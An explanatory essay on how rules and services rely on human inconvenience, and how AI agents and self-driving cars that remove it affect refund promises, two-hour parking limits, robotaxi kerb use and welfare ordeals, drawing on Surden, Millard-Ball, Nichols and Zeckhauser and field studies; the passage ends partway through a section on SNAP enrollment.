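# Rules that rely on human inconvenience and AI agents that remove it

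## How a rule can depend on inconvenience

A shop promises to refund the difference if the price of a television falls within a month of the sale. Few buyers claim the refund, because they have to notice the new price, look up the policy, find the receipt and fill in a form.

The shop can make a generous promise partly because so few people use it. The obstacle is often called friction, meaning the time, effort, attention or unpleasantness that an action involves, apart from any price in money. Many rules and services depend on friction. Free parking bays with a two-hour limit open up because drivers dislike coming back to move their cars, and an employer can read every application because each one takes an evening to write, which limits how many people apply. The written rule rarely mentions the inconvenience, so someone who read only the text would not guess that the rule depended on it.

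An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as a browser, email or a telephone line. Delegating a task to an agent spares the user the friction of doing it. If enough buyers delegate their refund claims, a shop's refund promise will cost the shop more than it planned for, even though the terms haven't changed. Some of the frictions that agents remove were useful, while others only wasted people's time, and it takes a little theory to tell them apart.

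### Latent constraints

Much of that theory predates AI agents. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) began with Lawrence Lessig's list of things that restrain behaviour: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world. Each works by placing a burden on conduct. Law threatens a penalty, a market charges a price, norms bring disapproval, and the state of the world makes some acts laborious or impossible. Lessig called the last of these "architecture". Surden preferred "structure" because "architecture" suggests a designer, and many of the constraints on people were never designed.

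Structural constraints can be explicit or latent. Fences and encryption are explicit constraints because somebody built them to keep others out. A latent constraint exists because an act happens to take a lot of effort or money with the technology of the day. Surden's main illustration is the paper court record. A single case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents, some of them hundreds of pages long, which may contain a person's social security number or bank details. To find those details, a stranger had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through them. This took so much labour that nobody did it routinely or on a large scale. That protection disappeared when courts put searchable documents on public websites.

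Latent constraints escape notice because officials have little reason to ask what is limiting unwanted conduct as long as it stays limited. The lack of a law against a practice therefore does not show that anyone decided to allow it, since the practice may have been too tedious to need a law. When technology makes the practice easy, the effect is like repealing a statute without a legislative debate or vote. Surden saw that people who want a new law to replace the lost constraint can use this comparison to present the law as continuing a right they already had. The argument sounds worse coming from the shop, which would be claiming a right to benefit from its customers' forgetfulness.

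He also thought that structural constraints fail more abruptly than laws do. A speed limit deters by degrees, with bigger fines for bigger offences, and some drivers break it every day. A driver whose car cannot exceed 100 miles an hour has no such choice until someone finds a way round the limiter. Copyright rules similarly relied on copying a book being slow and expensive, until photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made it quick and cheap. Publishers responded with digital rights management, software that blocks copying, which replaced a latent constraint with an explicit one.

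Nobody designs a latent constraint to target particular conduct, so it restricts harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful. Laws have the same fault in a milder form. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour forbids some safe driving at 67. The labour of searching paper files held back identity thieves, but it would equally have held back a tenant checking how often a landlord had been to court. Surden therefore advised against restoring a lost constraint in full. His rule of thumb, "least constraint", is to restrain only conduct known to be undesirable and let people enjoy whatever else the technology allows. He suggested that policymakers ask which constraint the technology is weakening, what unwanted behaviour that constraint held back, and what other mechanism could hold back that behaviour while leaving other uses open.

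Those questions also apply to AI agents, but they don't fully cover cases where no individual act is bad. Surden wrote about privacy, where there is usually a bad act to single out. A shop's refund policy invites claims, so any trouble comes from the number of them. Separating good acts from bad ones does not help here, and the shop has to decide how much of its promise it meant to honor.

### Benefit against cost

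Surden draws on Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime, in which people break a law when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection and conviction). Friction is simpler because the person bears it in advance and with certainty. Let *b* be the expected benefit of an action, which is its value to the person multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Let *c* be the friction cost, measured as the most the person would pay to avoid the trouble. The person acts when *b* is greater than *c*.

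The rule largely fixes *b*, since the policy sets who can get a refund and how big it is. Technology strongly affects *c*. When *c* falls, use rises even if the rule stays the same.

In this example, five customers of the shop have price drops of different sizes, and every claim succeeds, so *b* is just the refund. For each customer, the trouble of doing everything by hand is equivalent to losing $50. It falls to $20 with an agent that prepares the claim but whose work needs careful checking, and to $5 with an agent that needs only a quick approval.

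| Customer | Refund (*b*) | *c* = $50 | *c* = $20 | *c* = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $300 | claims | claims | claims |
| Ben | $80 | claims | claims | claims |
| Carla | $40 | – | claims | claims |
| Dev | $25 | – | claims | claims |
| Elif | $10 | – | – | claims |
| Claims made | | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Shop pays | | $380 | $445 | $455 |

From the first column of claims to the last, the number of claims rises by 150%, but the money paid out rises by only about 20%, because friction had kept away the customers with the least to gain. If a clerk reads each claim, the shop may run out of clerk time long before it runs out of money. This is one way to get what some writers call agentic flooding, in which AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service.

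The model may also explain why some latent constraints collapse suddenly and others gradually. Suppose the five refunds had all been between $30 and $45. Nobody would claim at a cost of $50, and the shop might think its customers had forgotten the policy, but all five would claim at $20. Paper court records were probably similar, since few strangers would gain enough from someone else's file to justify a day in a records office, but many would spend a minute on a search. When the benefits vary more, as in the table, use rises gradually as the cost falls.

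The model leaves out three things that matter later. First, *c* differs between people. Ben, for example, may have a good claim but two jobs and no printer. Economists call a burden an ordeal when it has no value in itself but sorts applicants by how much they want or need the benefit, and much of the argument about ordeals concerns people in Ben's position. Second, *b* can change. When agents for forty people try to book the same appointment, each person's chance of getting it falls, and so does the expected benefit. Third, some customers don't know there is something to claim. A buyer who never sees the new price makes no comparison, and software that watches prices removes that obstacle before there is any form to fill in.

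### Intended, relied-upon and accidental friction

The same tedious refund form can have quite different standing, depending on what hangs on it.

Suppose the shop's finance department set the terms of the guarantee by looking at past payouts, and the guarantee would lose money if every eligible buyer claimed. Even if the form is long only because the software is old, it is a relied-upon friction: without it, the rule or service would not achieve its purpose or stay within its capacity. If the managers made the form long to hold claims to a number they could pay, it is an intended friction, which is a relied-upon friction that someone put there deliberately. If the shop would be happy to pay every claim, the friction is accidental. Nothing depends on it, and removing it is an improvement. Surden's paper records were a relied-upon friction that nobody intended, and his fence was an intended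 one.

Friction is not justified just because it is deliberate. For example, a shop might lengthen its claim form to avoid paying money it has promised. This is usually called sludge, meaning friction that keeps people from something they want or are owed, often to the benefit of whoever imposes it.

One way to classify a friction is to imagine that it vanished overnight for everyone and ask whether the rule would still do its job within its budget. Institutions rarely know the answer, because they record how many people acted despite the friction but not how many others stayed away because the benefit was slightly too small to justify the inconvenience. In the table, the shop would have a record of two claims but none of Carla.

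Relied-upon friction does at least four jobs:

- It rations a scarce good, such as a parking space or a doctor's appointment, when more people want it than can have it.
- It sorts applicants, so that people who want or need a benefit least drop out.
- It signals interest or quality, because an insincere sender would not spend the effort.
- It slows a decision, leaving time for second thoughts.

It is easy to underestimate how much of ordinary life depends on these jobs. Arvind Narayanan's web page *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects fifty examples, with evidence up to August 2026. They include cover letters, customer complaints, public comments on proposed regulations, freedom of information requests, insurance claims and dating-app messages. He grades the evidence and flags many items as unverified or as coming from companies with something to sell, so the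 list is a better guide to how many areas are affected than to how much any one of them has changed. One entry reports a fall in *c* at a California cybersecurity firm, where the time to draft a personalised sales email dropped from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

Most of the fifty concern the work of producing something, usually text, and a chatbot can do that work. A sender who uses a chatbot still has to find out where the text goes, submit it, wait, and follow up if no reply comes, but an agent can handle those steps too.

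### Consumer agents in late 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, agents that ran a person's errands were mostly a product for enthusiasts. Meta and OpenAI have since each released one to the general public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, presented Muse as a personal agent that acts proactively on its user's goals. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. According to Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it every day, and that they shopped with it and connected it to their email and calendars. Meta means to keep Muse free for most people. It plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps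 them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. The fee gives Meta a reason to make buying effortless that does not apply to returns.

OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 and brought them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Each one has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the launch announcement (OpenAI, *dots のご紹介*, 2026). Users choose what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with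 your dot*).

*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the OpenAI post that announced the December expansion, already includes a refund claim like Ana's among its example uses. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user no longer has to notice the price drop, look up the policy or do most of the form-filling, so *c* shrinks to a moment's attention and some trust that the Dot has read the policy correctly.

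How much trust it deserves depends on the task. OpenAI's *LifeVal* benchmark tests models on 169 everyday errands, from finding childcare to government paperwork, including an application in Texas for SNAP, the American food benefit. 박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, took the scores from OpenAI's chart. The average rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with most of the gain coming by March 2026. These scores are average rewards and may include partial credit, so 80.6% does not mean that the model finished four errands in five. OpenAI has not published the full task list or the grading method.

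*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test, found a lower success rate. It gave 77 everyday digital tasks to 23 combinations of agent and model, and passed a result only if it scored at least 85% overall with no part badly deficient. The two best combinations, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of the tasks, and the pass rate across all runs was 32.30%. Even the strong agents often lost marks for claims that went further than the web page they cited. Many of these tasks ask for research, a comparison or a plan, which is harder to get entirely right than a form whose answers are already in the user's inbox. Still, a careful user has to check the work, which is also friction, so for many errands in late 2026 the $20 column of the table is more realistic than the $5 one.

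Delegation also costs money, though the user may not notice. 박정환 gives OpenAI's estimates for a single LifeVal attempt at the highest effort setting as $9.65 with GPT-5.6 and $20.04 with GPT-6 Astra. At the higher price, getting Elif's $10 refund would cost twice what it is worth. If she pays a flat monthly subscription, she doesn't see this cost and has no reason to hold back within her usage limits. The price is also falling. Forlini reports that, according to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks.

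An agent with a browser and a computer in the cloud cannot stand at a counter, give a fingerprint, sit a driving test or move a parked car. But it can fill in the paperwork beforehand, book the appointment and remind its user when to leave the house. The physical step is then the only inconvenience left, so any restraint that the whole procedure used to provide now depends on that step.

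## Parking limits: obeying the words of a rule while defeating its purpose

An agent with only a browser can't move a user's parked car, but a self-driving car can move itself. Two-hour parking limits are a good example of what happens then, because the rule is short and its purpose is familiar.

Towns limit parking time because kerb space near shops is scarce. Without a limit, people who work nearby arrive first and keep the spaces until evening. This happened in Oklahoma City, which installed the first parking meter in 1935 so that shoppers could find a space, as Millard-Ball (2019) recounts in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*. A time limit is meant to produce the same turnover without charging drivers. Most shoppers leave within two hours anyway, but a shop worker would have to go out three times a day to look for another space, and will usually park somewhere else.

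A parking rule may not mention the friction it relies on. One Wisconsin ordinance, *Two-Hour Parking*, forbids parking on certain streets "for a continuous period of longer than two hours" during the day. Under a literal reading, moving the car one space ends one period and starts another. The town can tolerate that reading as long as few people take advantage of it, so the nuisance of moving the car is a relied-upon friction.

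### The Tesla in Janesville

In autumn 2018, Janesville, Wisconsin, began enforcing a two-hour parking limit downtown. According to a notice from the Janesville Police Department, *JPD set to increase parking enforcement downtown*, drivers would get warnings during October and tickets from 1 November. The notice gives no year but fits the 2018 date.

D. Shawn Kennedy owned a Tesla with Summon, a feature that moves the car a short distance with nobody in it. On 31 October he posted a video of the car backing into an empty space while he controlled it with a phone app from the window of his downtown office. According to Paez in *Video Shows Tesla Owner Cleverly Using Autopilot to Evade Parking Tickets*, Kennedy wrote that he now did this every two hours. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied "Cool haha". Gizmodo Australia pointed out that Summon could move a car no more than 39 feet and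 that the trick failed if another car was in the way.

Kennedy still had to remember the time and check that the next space was free, but he no longer had to go outside. There is little sign that the trick caught on. Six years later, an Electrek writer complained in *Tesla updated its Summon feature* (2024) that he could not use Summon to swap his cars between the driveway and the street, partly because the street was a public road.

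Kennedy's conduct is hard to classify. Waymo's illegal parking in San Francisco is plain rule-breaking. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the city gave the robotaxi company 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. If the company treats the fines as a running cost, the city can raise them. A shopper who leaves after an hour obeys the rule in the ordinary way. If Janesville's ordinance had the same wording as the one quoted above, Kennedy obeyed it too, but in a way that its makers assumed hardly anyone would. In that case, a higher fine would not deter such conduct, because it is not an offence.

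A council could know about this gap and leave it open because using it was so tedious, so the gap is not necessarily a drafting mistake. Drivers were moving their cars by hand long before Summon, and a parking supervisor quoted by Your Observer was familiar with their methods. When a rule's purpose is on record, it is easy to tell whether the council would have chosen the same words if moving a car had taken no effort. The Wisconsin city of Neenah, for example, bans "re-parking" in its time-limited areas, and its *General Parking Rules* explain that the aim is to keep spaces available for downtown visitors. People would disagree about the purpose of many other rules, and a driver could fairly say that he has only the wording to go by. Whether a car's software should decline to help him is a separate question.

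### How free moves change the choice

Suppose moving the car costs an office worker $5 in time and interruption. Parking for eight hours under a two-hour limit takes three moves, or $15, so the worker uses a garage that charges $12 for the day.

Parking at the kerb becomes the cheaper choice when a move costs less than $4. At $1 a move, roughly Kennedy's position at his window, a day at the kerb costs $3. If moves cost nothing, so does the day, and one car takes up eight hours of kerb space that could have served four two-hour visitors. Ten workers doing this on a street with 20 spaces would cut the number of such visits it can handle from 80 a day to 40.

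Tightening the limit doesn't help much. A one-hour limit would require seven moves, which would cost $35 at the old $5 a move but only $7 at $1, still less than the garage. The shorter limit would also push out visitors who wanted to stay for lunch.

### Millard-Ball's cruising cars

Adam Millard-Ball, a transport planner then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked out what might happen if moving a car became almost free for everyone who drove into a large city. He assumed that most self-driving cars would belong to individuals. After dropping its owner downtown, a car could avoid paid parking by finding a free space on a street further out, going home, or cruising, which means driving around until the owner is ready to leave.

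The free spaces raise the same problem as Janesville, on a larger scale. Millard-Ball estimated that San Francisco had about 35,000 empty free spaces, while about 18,200 cars were in paid parking downtown at the busiest hour. Some 11,000 of the empty spaces were in residential permit zones, where visitors can typically park free for two hours. He omitted the cost of moving the car every two hours because it was negligible. For a trip to the Ferry Building, on the waterfront, sending an electric car to a typical permit block and back would cost $1.46, however long its owner stayed.

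By his estimate, a cruising electric car costs about 23 cents an hour to keep switched on, plus 12 cents for every kilometre it drives. At 14 km/h, the average on downtown main roads in the afternoon peak, that comes to nearly $2 an hour. At 2 km/h it is 48 cents. A cruising car therefore saves money by finding the slowest traffic it can. When several cars do this, they slow one another down, which makes the street even cheaper for cruising and attracts more of them. In game theory this is a coordination game, in which each player does better by choosing what the others choose, and the cars can do this without communicating.

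To see how slow the streets would get, Millard-Ball put 7,500 cruising cars into a traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco with no other traffic. At each junction, a car turned onto the slowest street available, avoiding only those so jammed that it might not get back to its owner in time. By the time 4,000 cars were circling, their speed had dropped below 2 km/h (about 1.2 mph). Cars that turned at random went about 5 km/h faster. The university's press release, UC Santa Cruz's *Mean streets*, reports that as few as 2,000 cars would slow traffic to less than 2 mph (3.2 km/h). The two figures may be different points on the same curve, but the press release omits that the crawling was limited to a small part of the street network.

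Millard-Ball then assigned each trip its cheapest option. Cruising was cheapest for 40% of trips, free street parking for 13% and going home for 8%, and the rest already had free parking. The average cost of parking fell from $4.66 a trip to $0.48. He applied a standard elasticity of −0.3, a measure of how strongly drivers respond to parking prices, and estimated 98% more car trips. The extra driving to park or cruise brought the total increase in vehicle travel to 106%. This estimate applies the elasticity far outside its usual range, since cities rarely cut the price of parking by 90%. He offered the result as an illustration of scale "rather than a prediction".

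### Templeton's objections

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, replied within weeks. In *No, cars won't circle around in traffic to avoid paying for parking* (Templeton, 2019), he listed four errors and said he thought correcting any one of them would eliminate the problem.

He argued first that driving at under 2 mph is difficult and illegal, and added in the comments that California already bans driving slowly enough to impede traffic. This objection doesn't fully address the model, because the simulated cars drive normally and just choose slow streets, and it is hard to ticket a car for being stuck behind others. Millard-Ball also doubted that a law could target cruising itself, because an empty car might be on its way to pick up a parcel.

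Templeton also thought that slow driving would cost more than 50 cents an hour, though he later conceded in the comments that nobody really knew. Millard-Ball had tested a higher cost. At $1.98 an hour, only 6% of cars cruise, and much of the congestion disappears. Most of the others go to free street spaces instead, so the average cost of parking rises only to $0.69 a trip. Total vehicle travel still increases by 112%, slightly more than at the lower cost, because the free spaces are further away. So even if Templeton is right about circling, travel would still increase greatly, provided that cars can reach free kerb space without a driver.

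His third point was that parking will be much cheaper for self-driving cars, perhaps under 50 cents an hour. That would remove the reason to circle, but also most of the expense that now keeps commuters from driving downtown, which was Millard-Ball's other worry.

The fourth objection, which is harder to answer, is that a government that wants to stop antisocial driving by robots can deal with a dozen companies instead of a million drivers, and those companies need its permission to operate. Templeton did not expect carmakers to risk their permits to save customers a few cents.

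### What robotaxis do between rides

Private cars that can park themselves across town are still too rare to test the model. Robotaxis provide a partial test, though their operators have different incentives from private car owners. Waymo pays for every empty mile and gains from having a car close to the next customer.

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025. About 54% of those miles had a passenger on board. The share driven to pick-ups fell slowly, while the share driven waiting for a request or repositioning showed no clear trend. The data combine waiting and repositioning, so they cannot show how much of that driving was aimless. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that human drivers for Uber and Lyft also drive more than 40% of their miles empty.

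California's robotaxis, though, are parked for about 58% of the time they are empty, according to a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans that Streetsblog NYC (2026) covered. None of these figures suggests that cars are seeking out traffic jams to save money, and Millard-Ball's guess that they would use free kerb spaces has proved more accurate.

In May 2026, residents of Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport, were frustrated by empty Waymos parking on their streets. One man told ABC7 Los Angeles, in *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026), that the cars stopped outside his house between six and twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning. Signs on the street banned airport parking, but the ban did not apply to robotaxis. A city councilmember said the practice broke city law. Waymo said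 parking between trips reduced congestion, but agreed to stop parking in Westchester between trips.

That supports Templeton, since a complaint to one company changed the behaviour of a whole fleet, at least in one neighbourhood. The support is limited, because Waymo responded to complaints rather than to a threat to its permit, which a city may not have the power to make. California's state agencies decide how many robotaxis can operate and where, and San Francisco has no say, as local transport advocate Chris Kucera points out in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026).

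Keeping the cars away from the kerb can make them drive more miles empty, though how many more is uncertain. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Waymo's policy manager, Arielle Fleisher, cites a model by researchers at Berkeley and Irvine in which waiting at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60%. Waymo funded that study, and Kucera objects that it compares kerb waiting with a ban that San Francisco does not have. Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* (2024) modelled Austin and found that empty miles fell by 25% when ride-hailing drivers parked instead of cruising, but passengers waited 18% longer.

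### Repairing the rule

The simplest fix is to make drivers move further. Eau Claire, also in Wisconsin, lets a car park on any downtown block for up to two hours once a day, after which it has to move to another block (City of Eau Claire, *Block Face Parking*). This rule would have stopped Kennedy, whose car could go only 39 feet, but it would hardly inconvenience the owner of a car that can drive round the corner by itself. At Millard-Ball's 13 cents a kilometre, each of the office worker's three moves would have to be about 31 kilometres long before the garage became cheaper.

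A daily limit for the whole downtown would work better, because drivers could no longer gain time by moving their cars. But it would also restrict someone who buys bread in the morning and comes back to see the dentist in the afternoon. Eau Claire's rule already has this effect on a single block. Surden's advice to restrain only the unwanted conduct suggests a more generous limit, such as four hours a day, which would allow the dentist visit and still keep the office worker from parking all day.

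Any such rule needs a way to recognise a car that has been there before. A chalk mark on a tyre wears off as the car moves, so officers have to record number plates, and Eau Claire uses automatic plate readers. The readers also remove a latent constraint, because logging every car that came downtown by hand took too much work. A city that only wants to enforce parking limits can delete the records at the end of the day.

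Charging for kerb parking removes the need to define what counts as moving the car. In the office worker's case, any price above $1.50 an hour makes eight hours at the kerb cost more than the $12 garage, whoever or whatever moves the car. At a price just above that, a two-hour visitor pays a little over $3. San Francisco already has a pilot scheme in which meter prices vary with demand. The drawback is that short-stay visitors, who parked for free under the time limit, now have to pay.

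Robotaxis complicate parking fees because they can drive around empty instead of parking. Kucera argues that a modest kerb fee would probably cost an operator less than driving around empty. Based on Millard-Ball's figures, the two cost the same at ordinary downtown speeds when the fee is about $2 an hour. A higher fee, if charged only for parking, would give cars a reason to keep moving. Millard-Ball therefore proposed charging for time on the public street whether a car is parked or moving, with a separate charge for distance or energy. He calculated that where parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs 48 cents, a charge of $3.52 an hour on cruising would remove its price advantage.

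In 2019 he thought such charges would be unusually easy to introduce because nobody owned a self-driving car, so nobody would object. By July 2026 Waymo had more than 3,500 cars across the United States, and the next month Fleisher argued for permits to wait at the kerb.

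## Forms and hassle as a way of sorting applicants

If a city's parking limits lose the inconvenience they rely on, the city can charge for kerb space instead. A welfare office can't easily do the same, because a fee would fall hardest on the people the benefit is for. Its applicants have to fill in long forms, hunt for old payslips, travel to an office and explain their situation to one official after another. Since the 1970s, some economists have argued that this hassle does some good because it deters people who could manage without the money.

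If hassle mostly deters people who need a benefit less, AI agents that take over the forms could leave less for those who need it most. If it mostly deters the neediest instead, the agents will correct a mistake. Field studies have found both patterns, even within the American welfare system.

### The ordeal argument

The best-known version of the argument is in Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). It starts from the problem that a government wants to give money to the people who would gain most from it, but can observe only stand-ins for need, such as reported earnings or medical bills. Someone who has a hidden income, or who could earn more and chooses not to, may look needy on paper. Nichols and Zeckhauser called such people impostors.

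A burden can separate needy people from impostors if it deters the impostors more. One reason it might is that the benefit is worth more to the needy. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a payment gives one eligible person 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. If meeting a requirement would lower each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the second won't apply, but the first still will and will gain 89 units overall.

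The burden may also be lighter for the needy. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, then paid for some care only in a hospital. Nichols and Zeckhauser reasoned that this condition is a small burden for very sick patients, who mostly want to be in hospital anyway, while someone with a mild complaint would rather stay at home. They made a similar case for requiring menial work at low pay, because people with few other options give up little by doing it, while an impostor loses time in which they could earn undeclared income.

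The argument also depends on people judging their own benefit and burden reasonably well. Otherwise, a person's failure to apply is weak evidence of how much they need help.

Even then, the benefit of sorting has to outweigh the 11 units of trouble, which do nobody any good. Without the ordeal, the two payments in the example produce 110 units of wellbeing. With it, the government saves one payment. If it gives that payment to another needy person, who also goes through the ordeal, the two payments produce 178 units. If no such person is waiting, the ordeal reduces total wellbeing from 110 to 89, and the only gain is the money saved.

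Nichols and Zeckhauser's paper was mostly about restrictions milder than ordeals, which it treated as the extreme case. Suppose a programme pays $5,000 in cash to people who report very low incomes, and those who really are poor spend $2,000 of it on basic housing. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested giving every recipient $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of that housing instead. Poor recipients lose nothing, but people with hidden incomes, who would rather live somewhere better, have less reason to apply. An AI agent does not weaken this restriction, because the applicant still has to live in the housing even if the agent fills in the form.

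### Where the argument can fail

Officials can observe more about applicants in some programmes than in others. Disability is hard to observe, and the US government collects no data on it outside the application process. In Indonesia, officials estimate a household's consumption from about 30 visible facts, such as its roof and whether it owns a motorbike, but these explain only about half of the variation in consumption. A worker's wages are often already in a government database, so asking the worker to prove them again tests how well they keep records.

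The usual argument for time-consuming ordeals is that a well-paid person loses more earnings by spending an afternoon in an office. But a poor applicant may have to walk there while a richer one rides a motorbike, and losing the same sum of money hurts a poor household more. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues therefore concluded in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that time spent applying might cost the rich more money but still do more harm to the wellbeing of the poor, in which case theory alone isn't enough to predict whom it will deter.

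Much of the work of claiming a benefit is also mental. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li showed that the same kind of model can produce the opposite of Nichols and Zeckhauser's result if the burden is cognitive and weighs more on people with less earning power. This is likely to happen with disability benefits, because the severe depression or brain injury that entitles someone to the money may also make a long form hard to finish.

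People may also misjudge what a claim is worth. Some behavioural economists argue that poverty uses up attention, so poor people are more likely to miss out on things worth many times the effort of getting them. If so, an ordeal would screen out some of the people with the most to gain.

A separate, moral objection is that making people perform pointless or humiliating tasks to get something they are entitled to may be wrong, no matter how well the tasks sort applicants. Better data on targeting would not resolve this objection.

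### Two hundred applicants

Suppose 200 people formally qualify for a benefit of 100. Half of them are needy, value the benefit at its full 100 and face hassle equivalent to losing 20. The rest value it at only 30 and face hassle equivalent to losing 50, perhaps because their time is worth more. The needy apply because they gain 80, while the others stay away because they would lose 20. The programme costs 10,000, all of which goes to needy people.

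An agent then cuts the hassle to 5 for everyone. The less needy now gain 25 by applying, so all 200 people apply, and either the budget doubles to 20,000 or the benefit halves to 50. If the benefit halves, the less needy still apply, because it is worth 15 to them and the hassle is only 5. The needy then gain 45 each, less than the 80 they gained when they did the forms themselves.

If 40 of the needy face hassle of 120 because they are ill, struggle to read or have nobody to mind their children, they don't apply, although they need the money as much as the other 60. Officials see 60 claims, all from needy people, and may well conclude that the form is working perfectly. Delegation brings in these 40 people, along with the 100 whom the ordeal was meant to keep out.

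| Situation | Needy claimants | Other claimants | Cost at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordeal, all the needy face hassle of 20 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ordeal, 40 of the needy face hassle of 120 | 60 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Everyone delegates | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Everyone delegates except those 40 | 60 | 100 | 16,000 |

Suppose the government has 10,000 to spend, enough to pay the full benefit to all 100 needy people. If everyone delegates and the benefit falls to 50, the 60 needy people who used to get through lose 35 each, and the 40 newcomers gain 45 each. The total gain to the needy drops from 4,800 to 4,500. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to people who previously got nothing. A check that could tell needy applicants from the others would avoid this choice, because all 100 needy people could then receive the full benefit with hassle of only 5.

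The last row of the table shows the worst outcome, in which delegation adds 100 claims from people with less need and none from those the ordeal shut out. This could happen if the people who find forms hardest are also the ones who have no agent or don't trust one with their bank records.

### Vouchers in Kenya and cash in Indonesia

The best evidence that an ordeal can be useful comes from a very mild one. In a study published in 2016, Pascaline Dupas and three colleagues looked for a way to give out chlorine solution for drinking water without wasting it on households that would never use it. According to J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, they recruited 1,118 parents of small children at four rural clinics in 2007 and 2008 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could buy bottles at half price. Another received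 a large free bottle straight away and a second a few months later. The third got twelve monthly vouchers, each good for a free bottle at a shop or the clinic.

Nearly everyone accepted the free bottles, but a few months later only 34% of those households had chlorine in their water. Usage was no different in the voucher group, even though parents redeemed only 40% of the vouchers. Having to keep a voucher and take it to a shop screened out 88% of the households that would have taken free chlorine and not used it, but few of those that would have used it. In the half-price group, only 12% of households had chlorine in their water. The buyers tended to be wealthier, whereas poorer households were more likely to redeem vouchers.

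So a small chore sorted people better than a small price did, but the sorting depended on parents doing the chore themselves. A service that automatically redeemed each voucher and delivered the bottle would come close to free distribution, with most of its waste.

Indonesia ran a larger test in 2011, when it extended a cash transfer programme to new areas. The programme was for roughly the poorest 5% of the population there and paid about $130 a year for six years. Alatas, Hanna and colleagues (*Self-Targeting*, 2016) worked with the government to assign 400 villages at random to one of two procedures. In half of them, officials followed their usual practice of listing households that might be poor, visiting them and enrolling those that passed a test of visible assets. In the other half, households had to travel up to a few kilometres to a registration site and wait to take the same test.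 Applying took about half a day.

Recipients in the application villages were much poorer than those in the other villages. Their consumption per person was 21% lower, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to get the benefit. Alatas and colleagues estimate that a programme that required applications would reduce the poverty gap, a measure of how far poor households fall short of the poverty line, by 29% to 41% more than one with the same budget that used the government's lists. Those who applied were also poorer than the asset test alone could show, so their decision to apply gave officials information that the test missed.

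But more hassle did not improve the sorting. The researchers also randomly varied the distance to the registration site, and longer trips reduced applications from rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. Even at its best, the system drew applications from only about 60% of the very poor.

Alatas and colleagues explain this with a model of the decision to apply. Better-off households stayed at home mainly because they expected to fail the asset test, and even a little hassle isn't worth a tiny chance of success. In terms of the shop refund example, the sorting came more from differences in *b*, the expected benefit, than from differences in *c*. Once there is enough hassle to put off people with almost no chance, adding more mostly deters people who do have a chance.

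Easier applications would weaken that mechanism, even with the test still in place. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 50 of them very poor. A very poor household passes the test 40% of the time, about the highest rate for any group in Indonesia, and every other household passes 2% of the time (an invented figure). If 30 of the very poor households and 95 of the others apply, about 12 very poor households and two others will get the money. If applying takes no effort and every household does it, those numbers rise to 20 and 19. Eight more very poor households get the money, but nearly half of it now goes to households that are not very poor, and officials have to run 1,000 tests instead of 125.

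### Food benefits and disability offices in the United States

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) came closer than any other study to testing what an agent does, although it used human helpers. In 2016, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo identified about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were not receiving SNAP food benefits but probably qualified because they were already on Medicaid. One third were sent nothing. Another third got a letter and a reminder postcard telling them that they probably qualified and giving them a number to call. The rest got almost the same letter, but their calls went to a charity whose staff filled in the application, helped gather documents and dealt with follow-up questions.

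After nine months, 6% of the people who weren't contacted were receiving SNAP, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who got the letter and help. Each extra person enrolled cost about $20 with the letter alone and $60 with help. The average benefit was around $1,500 a year, or about 15% of household income for eligible older people, so many had been missing out on a large sum that a letter and an hour or two on the phone could have secured.

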